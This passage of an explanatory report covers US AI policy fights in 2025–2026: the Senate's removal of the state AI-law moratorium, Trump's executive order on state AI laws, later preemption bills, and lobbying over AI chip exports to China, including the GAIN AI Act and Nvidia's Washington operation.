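Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had promised to remove the provision. Her state is the center of the country music industry and had recently passed a law protecting musicians from unauthorized uses of AI. On 29 June she announced a deal with Cruz, Communications Daily (2025) reported. The deal would have shortened the pause from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

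Blackburn abandoned the deal the next evening. She told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass children's safety and online privacy laws before it stopped states from protecting people. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily if Blackburn had not withdrawn. He blamed "outside interests", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

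The operative text of the amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell was "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

Opposition to preemption was weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the provision after his compromise collapsed, and other supporters probably did the same because they no longer expected it to survive. A vote on the compromise two days earlier might have been close. The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

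### Why the opponents won

The opponents had far less money for lobbying. Eight large technology companies, including Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI, spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Minkin's analysis for Issue One, *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*. That figure covers lobbying on all subjects, but no group that campaigned against the moratorium on safety grounds is known to have spent nearly as much.

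Every Democrat opposed the tax bill, so Republicans could lose only three of their own senators. At least four had told Bloomberg Government that they had reservations about the AI provision, enough to defeat the bill if they all voted against it. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted to remove the provision, Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep the freedom to innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years might be too long. Republican leaders also wanted to finish before the 4 July recess, and removing one small provision was an easy way to avoid a delay.

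Many of the opponents were Republicans with influence in the senators' states. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the provision, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who was a press secretary in Trump's first term, led the governors' letter to Congress, according to PBS. Some Republican senators valued their states' existing AI laws and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported. Tying the moratorium to broadband funding had helped Cruz satisfy the Byrd rule, but it also gave governors a financial reason to oppose the moratorium.

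The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the moratorium would limit states' ability to protect their citizens. Its opposition made it harder to present the moratorium as the conservative position, as Sacks had tried to by calling it the "correct small government position".

Parents whose children had died from online harms also appealed to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, said the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organize coalitions of more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators. It also helped collect over 25,000 petitions from voters and held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers.

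Little of this activity would appear in lobbying reports. The LDA does not count what public officials say in their official capacity as a lobbying contact, so a governor can call a senator without anyone filing a report. A parent who speaks to Congress without pay does not have to register either. Comparing the two sides' reported spending therefore leaves out some of the moratorium's most effective opponents.

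### The defense bill

The companies resumed their campaign within weeks. By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were asking the White House and Congress to block state rules, after five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI-related laws. On 19 November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language.

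This time they hoped to add preemption to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Other lawmakers were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the same bill. The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, so preemption would not have needed a connection to the budget. But the bill needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it without Democrats. The opposition that had defeated the moratorium in July remained, and Congress passed the bill without preemption.

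### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order repeats the industry's complaint about 50 different sets of rules. It also says that some state laws force developers to put "ideological bias" into their models, and cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example.

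The order uses litigation and federal money to pressure states. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.

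States on that list lose access, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", to some of the BEAD money left over after the administration cut the program's costs. Other agencies must consider whether they can attach similar conditions to their own grants. A state that already has an AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while receiving a grant. This resembles Cruz's proposal, except that Congress had not approved the condition.

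The order also asked two independent agencies to look for ways to override state laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

Trump's executive order did not suspend any state law, although Issue One has described it as a moratorium. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state statute, because the power to override state law comes from the Constitution, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress has authorized. Colorado's law was still on the books the day after Trump signed the order, and the administration would have had to persuade a court to block it. The order calls for legislation and describes its other measures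 as interim steps until a national standard exists. Its funding conditions could still have an effect similar to a moratorium's in any state that agrees not to enforce its AI laws.

The order asks White House advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. The exemption for child safety addresses one of the main objections to the moratorium. But the exemptions apply only to the proposed bill, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous.

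### Preemption in December 2026

A year later, Congress still had not passed a preemption law, and no court had endorsed the administration's theory. The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. In July, the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement that describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

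Colorado could have provided the first test in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, both sued over the state's AI law, but Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. EPIC said the new law removes many safety and testing requirements.

Proposals in Congress have become narrower. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft that would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The 2025 moratorium would have lasted more than three times as long and also covered laws on how people use AI.

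In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, but states could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would replace the state rules it blocks with federal ones.

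Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

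That would still leave companies facing different rules in different states, which they had lobbied to avoid. The bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulating AI.

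## The fight over AI chip exports to China

While AI developers spent 2025 lobbying over laws Congress had not yet passed, chipmakers already needed the government's permission for many exports, and the terms changed several times during the year. Nvidia and AMD wanted to keep selling AI chips in China, but a bipartisan group in Congress wanted American buyers to get priority.

### The rules in 2025

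The Commerce Department decides which AI chips need an export licence. In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended its controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy almost without limit, most other countries faced caps, and the existing restrictions on China stayed in place. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

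By then the administration had tightened the controls on China. Nvidia's main AI chip for the Chinese market was the H20, which it had designed to fall just below earlier limits. In April the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it up to $5.5 billion. The same requirement applied to AMD's MI308 and could cost AMD $800 million.

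The administration reversed itself in July and told both companies that it would grant the licences. In August they agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the two chips in China. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance by the measure used in US export rules.

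None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have written some conditions on chip sales into law, so that the administration could not trade them away without Congress.

### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted a version of the act on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Under the text in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted to sell an advanced AI chip to China or another arms-embargoed country would have had to certify four things when it applied for a licence:

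- It had offered the chips to US buyers first, on the same terms, and had given them at least 15 business days to respond.
- It had no backlog of US orders for the same chip or a comparable one.
- It could not foresee the sale creating a backlog or reducing production capacity for US customers.
- It was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than US buyers.

The amendment would have required the Commerce Department to reject any application without this certification, and the department could still have rejected applications that included it. The amendment also stated that US policy should be to deny licences for the most powerful chips.

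The amendment defined advanced chips broadly enough to include the H20. The chip's processing performance falls just below the amendment's limits, but the amendment also covered any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20 has about 4,000.

Banks introduced a revised version as a separate bill on 6 November. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have been easier to comply with than the earlier version. It would have counted an order toward a backlog only if the buyer had documented it, for example in a purchase order, and the seller could not deliver within normal commercial times. Chipmakers would not have had to publish prices or customers' names, and would have had to predict the effect on US supply for only the next 12 months.

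The revised bill would also have let a company that qualified as a "trusted United States person" ship chips to its own data centers in most countries without the usual license. To qualify, a company would have had to keep most of its computing power in the United States, pass annual audits or attest that it met the rules, and be no more than 10% owned by entities from countries of concern.

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would have addressed smuggling by requiring a way to check the location of chips after export, but it set no order of priority among buyers. The SAFE Act would have written existing limits on chip sales to China into law for 30 months. Chipmakers could not have avoided those limits by showing that US customers had all the chips they wanted, and a president could not have relaxed them in return for a share of revenue.

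### From the Senate to the final bill

By late September, White House adviser David Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). But Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had included it in his package of changes to the defense bill. On 9 October, the Senate passed the bill, including the act, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote covered the entire defense bill, so it does not show that 77 senators favored the chip provision.

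The House had passed its own defense bill without the act, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to include it. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, drafted a House version of the act at the end of October. Banks's November bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer.

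Administration officials then began calling senior lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to tell them to oppose the act. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 November that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs had joined Sacks's campaign. On 3 December, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that the act was not in the final defense bill. Neither chamber held a separate vote on removing it, although some headlines said Congress had "rejected" it.

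### How the industry split

Nvidia was the act's most prominent corporate opponent. Two of its largest customers, Microsoft and Amazon, supported the act, according to *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story republished by TTNews.

| Company | Position on the GAIN AI Act | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed | Public statements by the company and chief executive Jensen Huang |
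| Microsoft | Supported | Bloomberg's reporting |
| Amazon | Supported | Bloomberg's reporting |
| AMD | Unclear | The act would have restricted its sales too |
| Anthropic | Lobbied on it and publicly favored tighter export controls | Lobbying reports and public statements |

Microsoft and Amazon buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips for their data centers and compete with Chinese cloud companies for them. The bill would have put the two American companies' orders first. Axios reported that both companies liked the changes to the bill. The exemption for trusted companies is a likely reason, since both run data centers around the world.

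AMD's position is harder to establish. Axios reported that AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act in the third quarter of 2025, but that does not show whether it supported or opposed that bill or the GAIN AI Act. In September 2026 a small news site reported that AMD had joined Nvidia in lobbying against newer export limits (Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). AMD may have opposed the GAIN AI Act for the same reasons, but the report does not show that it did.

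Anthropic, which does not sell chips, listed both the GAIN AI Act and the Diffusion Rule in its lobbying reports for the third and fourth quarters, months after the administration had said it would rescind the rule. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in a January 2025 essay that export controls were essential to keeping the United States ahead of China in AI.

The two sides disagreed first about whether American buyers were short of chips. The September amendment stated that demand far exceeded supply and that US buyers were waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips. Warren said American customers should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*. Nvidia replied that it would never deprive American customers to serve anyone else. Tom's Hardware's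 *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* added that Chinese buyers could get only the H20, while Americans could buy far better chips.

But a factory that makes chips for China may still have less capacity for other chips, so the November bill applied the backlog test to any comparable product that used a similar production process or supply.

If Nvidia was right that no American customer was waiting, it could have certified this and kept selling, with some delay and paperwork. The act would have hurt the company most if the shortage was real. Nvidia's worry about the details was reasonable, since one unfilled US order might have blocked a large sale, and a competitor could have placed an order for that purpose. The November bill would have required the Commerce Department to write rules for requests that buyers did not make in good faith, but it did not specify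 what those rules should contain.

Supporters also argued on national security grounds that Chinese companies and the Chinese military would use American chips to compete with the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed to the B30A, a chip Nvidia was developing for China that was more powerful than the H20 and the H100 (MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*). This argument fits the GAIN AI Act less well than the SAFE Act, because giving Americans first refusal would keep chips out of China only while American demand exceeded supply. Both supporters and opponents expected the shortage to last. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) said the act would "effectively bar" Nvidia and AMD from selling controlled chips to China.

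The strongest argument against the act was that it could help China's chip industry. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Developers who write software for those chips may then keep using them. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned that the act could damage the global market for US chips. The administration made a similar argument, according to Particle.news' *White House Urges Congress to Reject GAIN AI Export Curbs*.

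China's policy weakened this case. Its government was already discouraging or blocking purchases of Nvidia's chips, so Chinese chipmakers had a protected market whatever Congress did. A year later, Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling the H200 there, although it still earned $2.4 billion a quarter from less advanced chips.

Critics also said that the act would leave US allies short of chips. Fedasiuk (2025), in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, called this a misunderstanding. The November text supports him, because its new licence requirement covered only buyers in countries of concern, or with headquarters or a parent company there. Critics had more reason to worry about the September amendment, which would have required licences for exports to most countries outside three groups, although its duty to offer chips to Americans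 first covered exports to far fewer countries.

### Nvidia's lobbying operation

Nvidia built most of its Washington operation during 2025. Its registration to lobby with in-house staff took effect on 31 March, two weeks before it announced the new restriction on the H20. Its first-quarter report for 2026 lists five in-house lobbyists, four of whom had held government jobs (Nvidia 2026).

Between them, they had worked for both parties. Stewart Barber had been at the White House and the US trade representative's office during Trump's first term. Zachary Isakowitz had worked for Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and a former chairman of the committee that oversees export controls. David Shahoulian had worked for the Biden administration and for Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat. Flynn Rico-Johnson had worked for two Democrats in Congress and then at the Federal Communications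 Commission until June 2025.

Nvidia also hired outside firms. The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect on 5 August and listed semiconductor trade and AI. The firm's lobbyists included Kathryn Hendrickson, a former White House and trade official. BGR Government Affairs began work on 14 August. The Vogel Group started before the 15% revenue agreement and BGR started after it, so Nvidia may have hired both firms to work on China sales in general rather than to stop one bill.

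BGR had useful connections for the defense bill. Two of its five lobbyists for Nvidia, Erskine Wells and Joseph Lai, had worked for Wicker, whose package included the GAIN AI Act. A third, Dan Greenwood, had handled relations with Congress for the White House. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported contacts with the House and Senate in the fourth quarter, but does not identify any bill or show whether anyone spoke to Wicker's office.

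The Vogel Group's third-quarter report is even less informative. It lists $40,000 in income and describes work on semiconductors and AI, with "no specific legislation introduced or pending in 2025 Q1" (The Vogel Group (2025)). The GAIN AI Act was before the Senate during the period the report covers, July to September. The firm's client, Nvidia, uses almost the same sentence in its own reports, so the firm probably copied it from an earlier one without updating the quarter.

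Anyone searching these reports for "GAIN AI Act" would therefore find Anthropic but miss two of the firms working for Nvidia. Searching by number would not solve the problem, because different versions of the act had different numbers. In the third quarter Anthropic listed the act as Senate amendment 3505, but the version Banks and Warren submitted on 2 September was number 3714. In the fourth quarter Anthropic listed House bill 5885, while Banks's revised Senate bill was number 3150.

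### Whether lobbying decided the outcome

Bloomberg called the omission of the act a lobbying win for Nvidia, whose lobbying spending had risen almost eightfold over the year. The company spent $1.9 million in the third quarter, three times as much as in the second.

The timing of that spending does not suggest that it simply bought the result. The Senate passed the act nine days after the end of the quarter in which Nvidia spent the most, and negotiators dropped it in the fourth quarter, when Nvidia spent less. Microsoft and Amazon together spent more than five times as much on lobbying in 2025 as Nvidia did, and they were on the losing side. Neither company is known to have made the act its top priority, though, so this is only weak evidence about how much money mattered.

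Huang also met Trump and members of Congress in Washington on 3 December, and afterwards called the act "even more detrimental to the United States" than the Diffusion Rule. The meeting is unlikely to have changed the outcome, although TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* noted that lawmakers removed the act not long after he met the president. Bloomberg published its story before 1 p.m. on the day of the meeting, and two weeks earlier Axios had put the act's chances at "slim to none" because of the White House's opposition.

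The White House campaign is the best-supported immediate cause. Republican leaders had little reason to fight their own president over a provision that the House had never passed, and officials had told at least one of them to oppose it. The administration opposed the act because it wanted American chips to dominate world markets. Akin Gump reported that the administration also feared the act would conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China. Those deals gave the government a share of the revenue.

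It is unclear how much Nvidia shaped the administration's view. Axios reported that Huang had persuaded key officials that the United States would benefit if an American company served the Chinese market. But when he asked Trump to discuss AI chip sales with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, officials fought over the request and it failed. Sacks had repeatedly promoted chip sales to China as a way to extend American technological leadership. Huang's influence on the White House probably helped Nvidia more than its outside lobbying firms did, but nobody has shown that the administration would have supported the act without him.

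### The export bills of 2026

Nvidia was more specific in its report for the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $1.29 million on lobbying. It named the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the next annual defense bill. On trade, it reported contacting Congress, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, and three White House offices, including the National Security Council.

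The AI OVERWATCH Act is much stricter than the GAIN AI Act. It would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, whether or not American buyers wanted them. Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Faisal (2026) reported these details in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, citing Bloomberg.

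Banks got the act into the Senate's defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one needed.

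A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers instead of importing them. The AI OVERWATCH Act now includes language on the same problem.

Concern about smuggling had made Nvidia's position harder to defend. Huang testified before Scott's committee on the day of the endorsement and acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Trump still supported him publicly. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that America should always have access "to the most advanced chips first", a principle close to the one behind the GAIN AI Act.

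Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired "dozens of lobbyists" the previous year to oppose the GAIN AI Act. Both figures roughly match the published totals for 2025, about $5 million and 28 AI lobbyists, but those totals also include lobbying on other matters.

As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders expected to release the final defense bill within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it, before any of the three export measures could become law.
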